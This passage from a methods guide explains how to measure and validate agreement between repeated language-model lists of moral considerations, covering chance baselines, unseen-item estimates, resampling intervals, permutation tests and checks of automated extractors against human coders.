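Braylan and colleagues propose two measures that use all the distances instead of the averages. The first, *sigma*, is the share of within-item distances that would be unusually small by chance. A distance between two answers to the same item counts toward sigma if fewer than 5% of the between-item distances are at least as small. (Their version first smooths the between-item distances into a continuous curve.) In two hypothetical datasets that both had an alpha of 0.33, sigma was 0.26 for the one whose distances overlapped heavily and 0.98 for the other.

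The second is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) gap from the previous section, which they recommend for choosing a distance function. The table shows the results for the translations, with the distance functions ordered from expected worst to expected best, based on earlier research.

| Distance function | What it compares | Alpha | KS | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | edits needed to turn one translation into the other | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
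| BLEU | shared sequences of words | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | the same, adapted to single sentences | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | embeddings of the words | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Alpha ranks the crude edit count above BLEU and GLEU, while KS and sigma both give the expected order. The KS figures must be the gaps themselves, not 1 minus the test's p-value as Braylan and colleagues describe them, because with about 11,000 within-item distances the p-values would be practically zero. Sigma is less dependable than KS for choosing a distance. On a synthetic dataset of points marked on images, with simulated errors, sigma ranked the most widely used measure below a coarser one, while KS ranked them correctly.

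For the six invented lists, five of the six within-dilemma Jaccard distances are smaller than every distance between a nurse list and a forest list. The sixth ties with the smallest of those nine distances and doesn't count, so sigma is 0.83. This is much higher than the alpha of 0.40, but sigma measures something narrower. If two runs shared one code out of nine and lists from different dilemmas never shared any, sigma would be 1 even though the runs had little in common. A report of sigma therefore has to include the average overlap.

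Sigma can also be too low, which is why Braylan and colleagues call it a lower bound. If a taxonomy is so coarse that a fifth of the pairs of lists from different dilemmas match, sigma is 0 even when every run on a dilemma gives the same list. If the taxonomy is very fine, many runs on the same dilemma share no codes, so many of the distances between them are 1. A histogram of both sets of distances will show either problem.

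### Two baselines for chance

All of these measures depend on which lists represent chance. Lists from unrelated dilemmas are an easy baseline to beat, because almost any relevant list about a medication error would resemble other lists about that error more than it resembles lists about a forest.

Comparing lists from similar dilemmas provides a harder test. For the nurse, one dilemma could involve a patient who asks her to hide a diagnosis from his family, and another a colleague she finds asleep on a night shift. The setting and most of the people stay the same, but the conflict changes. If lists for the same dilemma agree more than lists for similar dilemmas do, the lists depend on the particular conflict as well as its setting.

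Psychologists have found a related pattern in property-listing tasks, where people name the properties of a concept such as "dog". *The role of variability in the property listing task* (Chaigneau, Canessa and colleagues, 2017) separates general properties, which many concepts share ("made of metal" fits both a flute and a fork), from distinctive ones. People tended to list fewer distinctive properties than general ones, and the distinctive ones tended not to recur in other people's lists. If moral lists follow the same pattern, the items that runs agree on will often be the least specific to the dilemma.

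Some items may be so general that they appear in every answer. Suppose each list has five values, and two lists share three values if they answer the same dilemma, two if they answer similar dilemmas, and none if the dilemmas are unrelated. The table shows what happens when every list, or every hospital list, gains one stock item.

| | Jaccard, same dilemma | Jaccard, similar dilemmas | Jaccard, unrelated dilemmas | Alpha, similar baseline | Alpha, unrelated baseline |
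|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stock item | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| "Honesty" in every list | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "Patient safety" in every hospital list | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Adding "honesty" raises the overlap between runs from 0.43 to 0.50, but it also raises the overlap in both baselines, so neither alpha changes much. "Patient safety" is absent from the lists for the unrelated dilemmas, so adding it raises alpha against that baseline to 0.50, and only the baseline from similar dilemmas corrects for this.

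Neither baseline shows whether a stock item belongs in the list. Patient safety matters in nearly every hospital dilemma, but the harder baseline discounts it, so a low alpha against that baseline doesn't prove that the model is unreliable. To test whether "honesty" is a stock phrase, a researcher can add a dilemma in which nobody has anything to hide, such as which of two patients should get the last free bed. If the model still names honesty, finding it in the nurse's lists is weak evidence that the model is responding to her situation.

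### Lists that leave things out

Two runs can also differ because each reports only part of what the model could have named. Suppose a model has 12 stable considerations for the nurse's dilemma and names a random five in each run. There are 792 ways to choose five from 12, and comparing a second run with the first gives these results:

| Considerations shared | Probability | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
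| 0 | 2.7% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 22.1% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 44.2% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 26.5% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4.4% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

The mean Jaccard index is 0.28, although the considerations never change. Alpha would be at most 0.28, even if lists from other dilemmas shared no items with these. A model that reported this way could not reach an alpha of 0.667, however stable its considerations were.

Chaigneau and colleagues measure overlap by the probability that an item from one list also appears in another. When all items are equally likely, this probability is the list length divided by the size of the pool. It is higher when some items are more common than others, so dividing the list length by the observed probability gives a minimum size for the pool. If lists average five items and an item recurs in another run 42% of the time, the pool must contain at least 5 ÷ 0.42, or about 12, items.

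#### Pooling the runs

A researcher with several runs per prompt can combine them before comparing prompts. In the example, ten runs together would name 11.9 of the 12 considerations on average. The table compares a paraphrase that leaves all 12 considerations in place with one that replaces six.

| | Mean Jaccard, one run of each prompt | Jaccard, ten pooled runs of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same 12 considerations | 0.28 | 0.99 |
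| Six of the 12 replaced | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Someone who saw only single runs would find low overlap in both cases. The pooled lists make the difference obvious.

Pooling hides changes in emphasis, though, because an item counts the same whether one run names it or all ten do. The researcher therefore also has to compare how often each item appears. If honesty appears in eight of ten runs of the original prompt and three of ten runs of the paraphrase, both pools include it despite the difference in frequency. That difference could still be due to chance. If 11 of the 20 runs name honesty and the prompt has no effect, a split at least this uneven happens about 7% of the time. If the researcher tests all 12 considerations separately, at least one is likely to show such a gap by chance.

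#### How many runs are enough

Anthropologists have long dealt with this problem because they often ask people to list everything they can think of in some category. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 28 sets of such lists from 1,147 interviews. It counts an item as salient if at least 20% of people name it. With full lists, the first ten interviews captured more than 95% of the salient items in nearly every set. With only the first three items of each list, ten interviews captured only 53%.

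The short lists also seemed complete sooner. With full lists, it took a median of 75 people before the next person would add less than one new item, but with three items each it took only 16. Similarly, if a prompt says "name three values", new items would soon stop appearing because each run reports so few, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has few considerations.

How much lists overlap also depends on the subject. Nearly everyone who listed fruits named apples (97%), but when people listed the characteristics of a good team leader, the most common answer in one group was "good listener", at 33%. Moral considerations are probably closer to the team leader example. These studies compared different people, whereas repeated runs come from one model, so the studies' sample sizes are only a guide. If the runs are independent, though, the same arithmetic applies to a single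 item, so one that appears in 20% of runs has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 14 runs.

#### Estimating what the runs missed

Ecologists use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) describes the *Good–Turing* estimate for bacteria. It estimates that unseen species make up the same share of the community as species seen once make up of the sample. For lists, it estimates the probability that the next item mentioned will be one no run has named yet.

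Suppose ten runs of the original prompt give 50 mentions of 11 values, which appear 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three values appear once, so the estimated unseen share is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. Suppose ten runs of the paraphrase also give 50 mentions. If the paraphrase leaves the model's considerations unchanged, about 3 of those mentions should be of values outside the original pool. If 14 are, partial reporting is an unlikely explanation.

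Other formulas estimate the total number of considerations. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* converts Good–Turing into a total for the distinct meanings in a model's repeated answers:

total = distinct items × mentions ÷ (mentions − items seen once)

Here that is 11 × 50 ÷ 47, or 11.7. Chao's estimate, which Weller and colleagues used for many of their lists, also takes account of the items seen twice. In its simplest form:

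total = distinct items + (items seen once)² ÷ (2 × items seen twice)

This gives 11 + 9 ÷ 4, or about 13.3, which is a lower bound because the data contain too little information about very rare items.

The estimates are sensitive to matching errors. If the matcher fails to match a value's only two mentions, it counts them as two values with one mention each. There are then 12 values, five seen once and one seen twice, and Chao's estimate rises from 13.3 to 24.5. The first formula's estimate rises only to 13.3, but that formula doesn't work when every item appears once. A researcher should therefore check the rarest items by hand before using either formula.

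Estimates based on frequencies also tend to undercount rare meanings when there are few answers, as Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Unseen Mass*. Some formulas assume that all items are equally common. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) tested two such formulas used by ecologists. They were accurate when items were equally common but did worse than a newer method on every other pattern. Weller and colleagues' two methods gave totals of 261 and 1,165 for one group's list of leadership characteristics, so estimates of the total number of considerations call for great caution.

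Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed version of Good–Turing to language models. They asked each of nine models for 20 mathematical theorems at a time, 30,000 times. GPT-3.5 named 868 distinct theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals, including theorems not named, were 1,064 and 1,189, which reversed the ranking. The models often repeated a few famous theorems, such as Pythagoras's, and might similarly repeat honesty when listing values.

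When Li and colleagues held back part of the data, their estimates closely matched the number of new theorems in up to three times as many further answers, but the totals extrapolate to 100 times as many, which that test doesn't cover. Clearer instructions and requests for longer lists also increased the totals. An estimated pool therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a paraphrase that invites longer lists can enlarge it without introducing a new moral concern.

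For the same reason, comparing prompts on an equal number of runs isn't always fair. In *You Cannot Just Count*, Lagos, Chaigneau and colleagues warn that simply counting the properties people list ignores sampling variability and biases comparisons between groups. If one prompt produces longer lists, ten runs will reveal more of its pool than ten runs will for the other prompt. It is better to add runs for the other prompt until the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is about the same for both.

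### Intervals from whole dilemmas

An alpha or an average distance needs a confidence interval too. Canessa, Chaigneau and colleagues (2020), in *How to carry out conceptual properties norming studies as parameter estimation studies*, point out that figures calculated from property lists are estimates of unknown population values, and that researchers have usually overlooked this.

The usual way to get an interval for alpha is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates alpha. To use it, we have to choose what to draw. In the pilot study, each dilemma has 20 answers (four wordings with five runs each), which form 190 pairs. The 20 dilemmas together have 3,800 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each answer belongs to 19 of them and all the runs on one dilemma share whatever makes that dilemma easy or hard to agree on.

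Suppose the 3,800 distances have a standard deviation of 0.23, and the averages for the 20 dilemmas have a standard deviation of 0.12. Treating the distances as independent gives a standard error of 0.23 ÷ √3,800, or 0.004. Treating each dilemma as one observation gives 0.12 ÷ √20, or 0.027. A confidence interval based on the first standard error would be about seven times too narrow for a conclusion about dilemmas in general.

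The bootstrap should therefore draw whole dilemmas:

1. Draw 20 dilemmas at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and keep all the lists for each one.
2. Recalculate the observed disagreement, the expected disagreement and alpha.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the alphas.

When a draw includes the same dilemma twice, the expected disagreement between dilemmas must exclude pairs formed from the two copies. Otherwise, with 20 dilemmas, about one pair in 20 would compare a dilemma with itself, making chance disagreement look too low.

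Tamme and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling pieces of text from their interviews, but decided not to use them to judge whether differences were significant. Some pieces came from the same interview, so they weren't independent. The calculation also held the expected disagreement fixed, which left out part of the uncertainty.

An interval computed by resampling dilemmas applies to other dilemmas of the same kind, but only with the wordings that the study used. With fewer than about ten dilemmas, the interval also tends to be too narrow, so the researcher should publish the result for each dilemma.

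### Does a paraphrase add disagreement?

We can test a paraphrase by subtracting each dilemma's noise floor from the average distance between its runs with different prompts, then averaging these differences over all dilemmas.

Suppose the average for the 20 pilot dilemmas is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.09. The standard error is then 0.02 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.10, so the paraphrase adds some disagreement, though not much. An interval from −0.03 to 0.07 would not show whether the paraphrase adds any disagreement. To claim that wording makes no important difference, the researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the whole interval lies below that size.

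A *permutation test* estimates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. It shuffles the prompt labels among the runs of each dilemma and recalculates the difference many times. If wording has no effect, the true labels are no more likely than any others to give a large difference. Two extractions of the same answer should get the same label in each shuffle, because they resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

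The nurse's three runs show why so few lists can't settle the matter. Any of the three could have been the one from the paraphrased prompt:

| Run treated as the paraphrase | Between prompts | Same prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run C (the true labels) | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Run B | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Run A | 0.45 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The true labels give the largest difference, but that would happen by chance one time in three. With the forest dilemma included, there are nine combinations of labels, and two of them give an average difference of at least 0.12, the value for the true labels. The apparent effect of the paraphrase in the previous section is therefore not evidence of a real effect.

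The smallest possible p-value for a single dilemma is 0.33 with two runs of each prompt, 0.10 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.008 with five. A researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about the nurse's dilemma alone therefore needs at least four runs of each prompt, and more to detect a modest effect.

### What a high or low score may mean

The same score can have several explanations, and each has its own check:

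| Agreement | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High | the model's considerations are stable | change a relevant detail, such as whether the error did harm, and see whether the lists change to fit |
| High | stock phrases | add a dilemma where the phrase is irrelevant, and recalculate without items that appear in nearly every list |
| High | a coarse taxonomy | recalculate with the finer categories that the study fixed in advance |
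| Low | partial reporting | compare pools of ten or more runs per prompt |
| Low | runs divide the same subject more or less finely | recalculate with narrow items folded into larger groups |
| Low | missed matches | read the items that appear only once and look for synonyms |
| Low | the dilemma allows two readings | plot the distances between runs and look for two peaks |
| Low | the paraphrase changed the considerations | compare new items with the Good–Turing estimate, and item frequencies with shuffled labels |

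More than one explanation can apply at once. Stock phrases can keep agreement high while the rest of the list changes from run to run, so the overlap of the remaining items is worth calculating separately. In the invented codes for the nurse's dilemma, Harm and Honesty appear in all three runs. Without those two codes, the Jaccard index for Runs A and B falls from 0.60 to 0.33, and Runs B and C share no codes.

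A split between two readings of the dilemma is easy to miss because the average distance looks ordinary. Suppose five of ten runs treat the colleague's request as a plea from a friend and five treat it as a threat. If the distance is 0.2 between runs with the same reading and 0.8 between runs with different ones, the average over all 45 pairs is 0.53, although no pair has that distance. Rewriting the dilemma to rule out one reading should bring the average down to about 0.2.

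## Checking the extractor and the matcher against human coders

All of these explanations assume that the lists and matches are correct. If the extractor or matcher makes the same mistake every time, you can't detect it from the lists alone. To find such errors, people have to read the answers and do the extraction and matching by hand.

The extractor and the matcher need separate checks because their errors can cancel out. An extractor that adds a different made-up value in each run lowers the overlap score, and a matcher that accepts loose matches raises it. The score might then be about right for one prompt but badly wrong for another that produces longer answers.

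### Testing the extractor

The researcher first draws a random sample of answers, such as five for each of the pilot study's 20 dilemmas. The researcher should develop the extraction prompt on other dilemmas, as with the similarity thresholds. The sample should include both simple and complex answers. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025) found that human experts labeled complex sentences well but struggled with simple ones, while language models showed the opposite pattern.

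At least two coders then practice on answers that won't count. In *Whose Values?*, a study of social media posts, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) trained participants on four posts written to express particular values clearly, and participants had to find the right answer before moving on. They then rated four qualifying posts, and anyone who got fewer than two right had to stop. For lists, the practice round also shows where the instructions are unclear, and the researcher should settle the wording before the real coding starts.

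Working alone, each coder lists the components of every sampled answer and copies the sentence that supports each one, without seeing the extractor's list or the prompt. The coders then discuss their differences and agree on a final list. For example, in *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026), one coder had listed transparency as a separate value in a conversation. The other argued that the participant's remarks about transparency related to privacy, and they agreed to file it under privacy. The researcher should also save the original lists, because they show how much the coders disagreed before the discussion.

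People, not the matcher, should then compare the extractor's lists with the final human lists. Suppose 100 answers give these invented results:

| Type | On human lists | On extractor's lists | On both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 300 | 310 | 270 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Constraints | 100 | 70 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Stakeholders | 350 | 340 | 315 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| All | 750 | 720 | 645 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

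The overall figures look good, but the extractor misses 40 of the 100 constraints. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for recall on constraints is about 0.50 to 0.69, so a study mainly about duties or rights needs a larger one. It also helps to calculate precision and recall separately for each prompt, and to check how often the extractor records the right polarity.

### Testing the matcher

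The matcher's test should use the lists that the coders agreed on, so that the extractor's mistakes can't affect it. Two coders independently label pairs as they would to calibrate a similarity threshold, without seeing the matcher's output, and then settle their differences. The threshold or the judge's instructions must be final by then.

Most random pairs are as easy as "patient safety" and "loyalty", so it is more efficient to sample accepted and rejected pairs separately. The results then need weights. The 100 answers above contain 400 values and constraints. If each answer has four, comparing all the lists for the same dilemma gives 3,200 pairs. Suppose the matcher accepts 400 of these and rejects 2,800:

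| Matcher's verdict | Pairs | Labeled by people | True matches in sample | Estimated true matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 100 | 90 | 360 |
| Rejected | 2,800 | 200 | 6 | 84 |

Precision is 0.90, and recall is 360 ÷ (360 + 84), or 0.81. Ignoring the weights would give a recall of 90 ÷ 96, or 0.94. The estimate of 84 missed matches rests on only six pairs, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.92. Labeling more rejected pairs, especially those just below the threshold, would narrow this range.

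The researcher should report results for values and stakeholders separately here too. The researcher can then calculate the overlap between the same runs twice, once with the software's lists and matches and once with the coders'. If the two calculations give similar averages but very different scores for individual pairs of runs, errors are canceling out in the average.

### Approving a list is a different test

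Many studies skip independent coding and ask people to approve the model's output. Reviewers who only accept or reject items measure only precision. In the first table above, they would approve 645 of 720 items, or 90%, but would not find the 40 missing constraints.

Huang and colleagues had six reviewers check their extractor on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers were asked to think of the values they would have named, check that the extractor's list covered them, and check that its reasoning didn't infer too much or too little. They accepted the models' values in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%, ±3.3 percentage points) and the users' values in 93.8% (±5.6). But the reviewers saw the extractor's list, and the percentages count whole outputs rather than individual values, so they don't measure precision or recall. Agreement between reviewers wasn't tested either,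 so another reviewer might not have accepted the same 79.

Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers check a tenth of ValuePrism. All three annotators marked 91% of the values, rights and duties as good, and 87% of the labels for whether an item supports or opposes the action as correct. Unanimous approval is a strict requirement, but the annotators judged whether each item suited a situation, not whether GPT-4 had extracted it correctly from a text, so the 91% is weak evidence of how well an extractor would work.

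The crowdworkers could also add missing items, but did so only 0.35% of the time. Either GPT-4's lists were nearly complete or, as Sorensen and colleagues' description suggests, people found it hard to think of anything more. Reviewers can check a listed item against the text, but to notice an omission they have to work out what else belongs on the list, which takes about as much effort as writing it.

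A researcher can measure how often reviewers notice missing items by deleting some correct items before reviewers see the lists. If reviewers restore only one in five of the deleted items, their suggestions probably understate the number of real omissions by a factor of about five. The factor could be larger, because items that the extractor missed may also be harder for people to notice.

#### Anchoring

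Reviewers may also adopt the model's reading of a text. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this by having 410 annotators assign themes to excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston, which produced over 7,000 annotations. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

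Annotators who saw suggestions often followed them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers evaluated the models against these labels, measured performance rose significantly. These annotators also reported more confidence in most of the comparisons, but they were no faster. For the New York excerpts, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per annotation, compared with 54 without suggestions, although they spent some of that time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

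Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect, since annotators with and without suggestions failed the comprehension checks at similar rates. Labels that people chose after seeing a model's suggestions can't provide an independent test of that model, although some suggestions may have helped people notice a theme they would have missed. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which analysts produced different lists of topics depending on whether they had seen a model's list. That task is closer to listing values because the analysts had no fixed set of labels.

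Labels can also rank differently on reviewers' approval than on agreement with independent coding. In a study by Parfenova and colleagues, experts first labeled 15 sentences without seeing any other labels. They then rated one another's labels, the models' labels and a reference label that other coders had agreed on. The experts sometimes rated people's labels higher than those of models that came closer to the reference. An approval rate therefore can't replace a comparison with an independent list, even if the reviewers are experts.

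### How closely people agree

Two studies from 2026 found very different levels of agreement between independent coders. One, van der Veek's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses 20 conversations in which a chatbot helps people reflect on their values in decisions about public safety. Van der Veek and another researcher independently coded the conversations and found eight values, including privacy, safety and trust. Three models small enough to run on a consumer's computer then coded the same conversations.

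| | Two people, before discussion | Models against final human coding |
|---|---|---|
| Which values are present (kappa) | 0.924 | 0.870 to 0.896 |
| Order of importance (weighted kappa) | 0.820 | 0.536 to 0.570 |
| Importance from 1 to 5 (weighted kappa) | 0.860 | 0.470 to 0.513 |

The last two rows exclude values that both sides marked absent. The weighted kappas penalize large disagreements more than small ones. The models were good at identifying values but much worse than people at judging how important each value was, so a study that collects ranked lists needs to validate the ranks separately.

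The thesis's abstract gives a lower figure, 0.808, as the minimum kappa for identifying values. That figure also excludes values that both sides marked absent, but an ordinary kappa can't be positive without them. For two coders making yes-or-no decisions, kappa has the same sign as:

(both say yes × both say no) − (only the first says yes × only the second says yes)

If there are no cases where both say no, the first product is zero and kappa is zero or negative. The 0.808 must therefore come from a different calculation. The range in the table is safer to use.

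Even that range may be too high for other material. The participants often named their values outright, and the models' prompt defined four of the eight. Van der Veek also revised the prompt after trying it on at least one of the 20 conversations. Neither coder was an expert on human values.

Epstein and colleagues studied harder material with far more people. They collected 32,370 annotations from 1,079 Americans, who each rated 30 of 5,211 posts from X. Each annotation rated one post on 19 values from Schwartz's theory, using a scale from 0 to 6. A typical post had six raters. The table shows how closely one person's ratings of a post matched other ratings of it, on average:

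| An individual's ratings compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| another person | 0.201 |
| the average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| the trained model, adjusted to that individual | 0.334 |

These correlations make agreement look worse than it was. If two people each find one value in a post but choose different ones, they agree that the other 17 are absent, yet their correlation is slightly negative. If neither finds any values, the correlation is undefined and the post is excluded. Some of the disagreement is real, though. On the 0–6 scale, individuals differed from the average of the others by 1.6 points for caring and for humility, and by 0.4 for personal security.

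Some of the disagreement was also systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted how likely they were to see it in posts. The adjustment in the last row of the table used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions to improve predictions about other posts, which would not have worked if people had differed only at random. Coders who share a background may therefore agree partly because they make the same assumptions.

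The two studies differ in too many ways to compare their figures directly. In one, two researchers recorded which of eight values were present in long conversations about values. In the other, crowdworkers rated 19 values in a short post, which is a much harder task. Model answers to moral dilemmas are probably closer to the conversations, since they usually discuss values openly. But coders who write their own lists also have to decide where one value ends and the next begins, and neither study tested this.

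### What to compare the extractor with

The usual standard is a majority label, which for lists means keeping a component if at least two of three coders named it. A majority vote removes careless errors, but it also removes subtle components. If each coder independently notices a component with a probability of 0.9, the majority list includes it 97% of the time. If the probability is 0.2, the majority list includes it only 10% of the time, although at least one coder names it 49% of the time. When the majority list omits such a component, an extractor that correctly finds it gets a lower precision score.

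Discussion between coders has a similar risk, because one may defer to the other. It works best for correcting oversights, such as a sentence that one coder skipped. If the coders still disagree about what the answer means, both readings should stay in the record. For example, "fairness" in Run C has no single correct interpretation.

Another option is to compare how well the extractor agrees with each person to how well people agree with each other. An overlap of 0.60 with a human list would be poor if two people's lists overlap by 0.90, but quite good if theirs overlap by 0.55. Both measurements have to use the same kind of human list. Van der Veek's table compares people with each other before discussion but compares the models with the final coding, so the difference between its columns is only approximate.

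A model that predicts the typical reading can also match this human standard more easily, because its output lacks the individual quirks that make any two people differ. In Epstein and colleagues' results, the trained version of GPT-4o agreed with individuals more than they agreed with one another. This shows that it predicted a typical rating well, but the correlation was only 0.294.

#### The alternative annotator test

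*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three people who have annotated the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's annotations and the model's with those of the remaining people.

Suppose three coders read the answer behind the nurse's Run A and use the codebook from earlier:

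Coder 1 = {Harm, Honesty, Loyalty, Duty}

Coder 2 = {Harm, Honesty, Duty}

Coder 3 = {Harm, Honesty, Loyalty}

Extractor = {Harm, Honesty}

With Coder 1 left out, the extractor has a Jaccard index of 0.67 with each of the other two coders. Coder 1 has an index of 0.75 with each of them, so Coder 1 is closer to them on this answer. Suppose that over 100 answers, the extractor is closer on 35, Coder 1 is closer on 40, and they tie on 25. Ties count for both, so the extractor does at least as well as Coder 1 on 60% of answers, and Coder 1 does at least as well as the extractor on 65%.

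Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to do worse by up to a margin ε (epsilon). The observed gap is 0.05, and a t-test checks whether the true gap is smaller than ε. The extractor doesn't beat Coder 1 with ε at 0.15 (p ≈ 0.13), but it does with ε at 0.25 (p ≈ 0.01). The researcher therefore has to choose ε before seeing the results. The researcher then repeats the test for the other coders and corrects for multiple comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders, which here means two of the three.

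Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. Nine of the datasets had at least one combination of model and technique that passed. This count is generous because each dataset had up to 24 combinations. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also no longer current.

The original test requires the same people to annotate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement, which helps when a large team divides the answers among its members. It repeatedly draws a few human annotations for each item, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates agreement within the group. The model passes if the mixed groups agree about as well as the all-human ones. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the setups with real data.

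Passing the test isn't enough to justify relying on the extractor to compare runs, although Calderon and colleagues say that researchers can confidently rely on a model's annotations after it passes. The test measures whether the extractor is about as good as one more coder, so it's easier to pass when the coders agree poorly. It also doesn't show whether the extractor makes the same mistakes in every run, which can greatly affect the measured agreement between runs.

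### How extractor errors change agreement

In the invented codes, Runs A and B share Harm, Honesty and Duty, while only A has Loyalty and only B has Care. Suppose these codes are correct and the extractor makes one of the following errors:

| Extractor error | Jaccard index for Runs A and B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Misses each code 20% of the time, at random | 0.44 on average |
| Adds Trust to every list | 0.67 |
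| Misses Loyalty and Care in every answer | 1.00 |

Random errors lower agreement because the extractor often misses a code in one run and finds it in the other. Shared errors usually raise agreement, by adding the same item to both lists or hiding items on which the runs differ, but they can lower it by removing an item both lists share. For example, if the extractor missed Harm in every answer, the index would fall to 0.50.

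Chance correction doesn't remove either problem. Take a large study of one value, honesty, with these two models:

- A stable model names honesty in every run for half of the dilemmas and never for the other half. The extractor finds honesty 80% of the time when it is there, and wrongly reports it 5% of the time when it isn't.
- An unstable model names honesty in a random half of its runs, whatever the dilemma. In half of the dilemmas, such as those about concealment, the extractor always lists honesty because the topic suggests it. It makes no errors in the others.

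| | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model, perfect extractor | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Stable model, random errors | 0.208 | 0.489 | 0.58 |
| Unstable model, perfect extractor | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| Unstable model, shared errors | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.33 |

The first model is perfectly consistent, but its alpha falls to 0.58. The second ignores the dilemma entirely, yet its alpha rises to 0.33.

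The pilot study's variance calculation can subtract random errors, which differ between two extractions of the same answer, but not errors that appear in both. Using a second extractor model may not reveal these repeated errors either, because different models can make the same ones. The models in van der Veek's thesis agreed more with one another on which values were present (kappas of 0.921 to 0.948) than with the final human coding (0.870 to 0.896). Coders also compared pairs of summaries of what a value meant to a participant. They rated 57% to 71% of the pairs from two models as mostly or completely equivalent, but only 38% to 46% of the pairs from a model and a person.

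Extractor errors can also create an apparent effect of wording. Suppose a model names honesty in every run with both prompts, but the paraphrase produces longer answers. If the extractor finds honesty in 90% of the original answers and 70% of the longer ones, two lists from the original prompt disagree about honesty 18% of the time, while lists from different prompts disagree 34% of the time. The extractor causes the entire 16-point gap. Two lists from the paraphrase disagree 42% of the time, so the noise floor averaged over both prompts is 30%. Subtracting this average instead of the original prompt's 18% reduces the false effect to 4 points, and comparing the extractor's recall on the two prompts shows that the extractor caused it.

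### Correcting the estimate with human coding

If the extractor makes too many errors, the researcher can use a human-coded sample to correct the final estimate. Calderon and colleagues cite several such methods. They include prediction-powered inference, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, and design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues, both from 2023. The simplest form of the correction is:

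corrected average = software's average over all the data + average of (human result − software's result) over the human-coded sample

The pilot study has 800 pairs of runs that share a prompt. Suppose the software gives them an average Jaccard distance of 0.40. People code both answers in 60 randomly chosen pairs and match the items. On those 60, the average distance is 0.33 with human coding and 0.42 with the software, so the correction is −0.09 and the corrected average is 0.31. The correction accounts for shared errors as well as random ones because it compares the software's results directly with human results.

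Human coding of the 60 pairs alone would give an estimate of 0.33, also without bias from the software, so the software's results are worth adding only if they make the estimate more precise. If the human distances have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of their average is 0.032. If the software's distances have the same standard deviation, and the differences between the human and software distances have a standard deviation of 0.20, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.027. Both standard errors treat the pairs as independent, which is optimistic when several pairs come from one dilemma. If the extractor is so poor that the differences vary more than the human distances do, it would be better to ignore the software.

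Design-based supervised learning also works when people code some items more often than others, as long as the researcher sets the probabilities and records them. The software's result stays as it is for items that nobody coded. For the others, the method uses:

software's result + (human result − software's result) ÷ probability of human coding

Suppose the software gives a pair of runs a distance of 0.50, human coding gives 0.20, and the pair had a 10% chance of being selected for human coding. The adjusted value is 0.50 − (0.30 ÷ 0.10), or −2.5. This value can be negative, although a real distance cannot, because the pair also represents about nine similar pairs that nobody coded. The average over many pairs is still right. If people choose suspicious-looking pairs by hand, the selection probabilities are unknown and the correction fails.

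#### Limits for lists

These methods correct averages, not individual lists. If the formula were applied to whether a single list contains honesty, it could give 10 or −9 instead of 1 or 0, and a Jaccard index calculated from such values would be meaningless. The researcher therefore has to correct the distance between lists, or the frequency of a component, and accept that some of the lists are still wrong.

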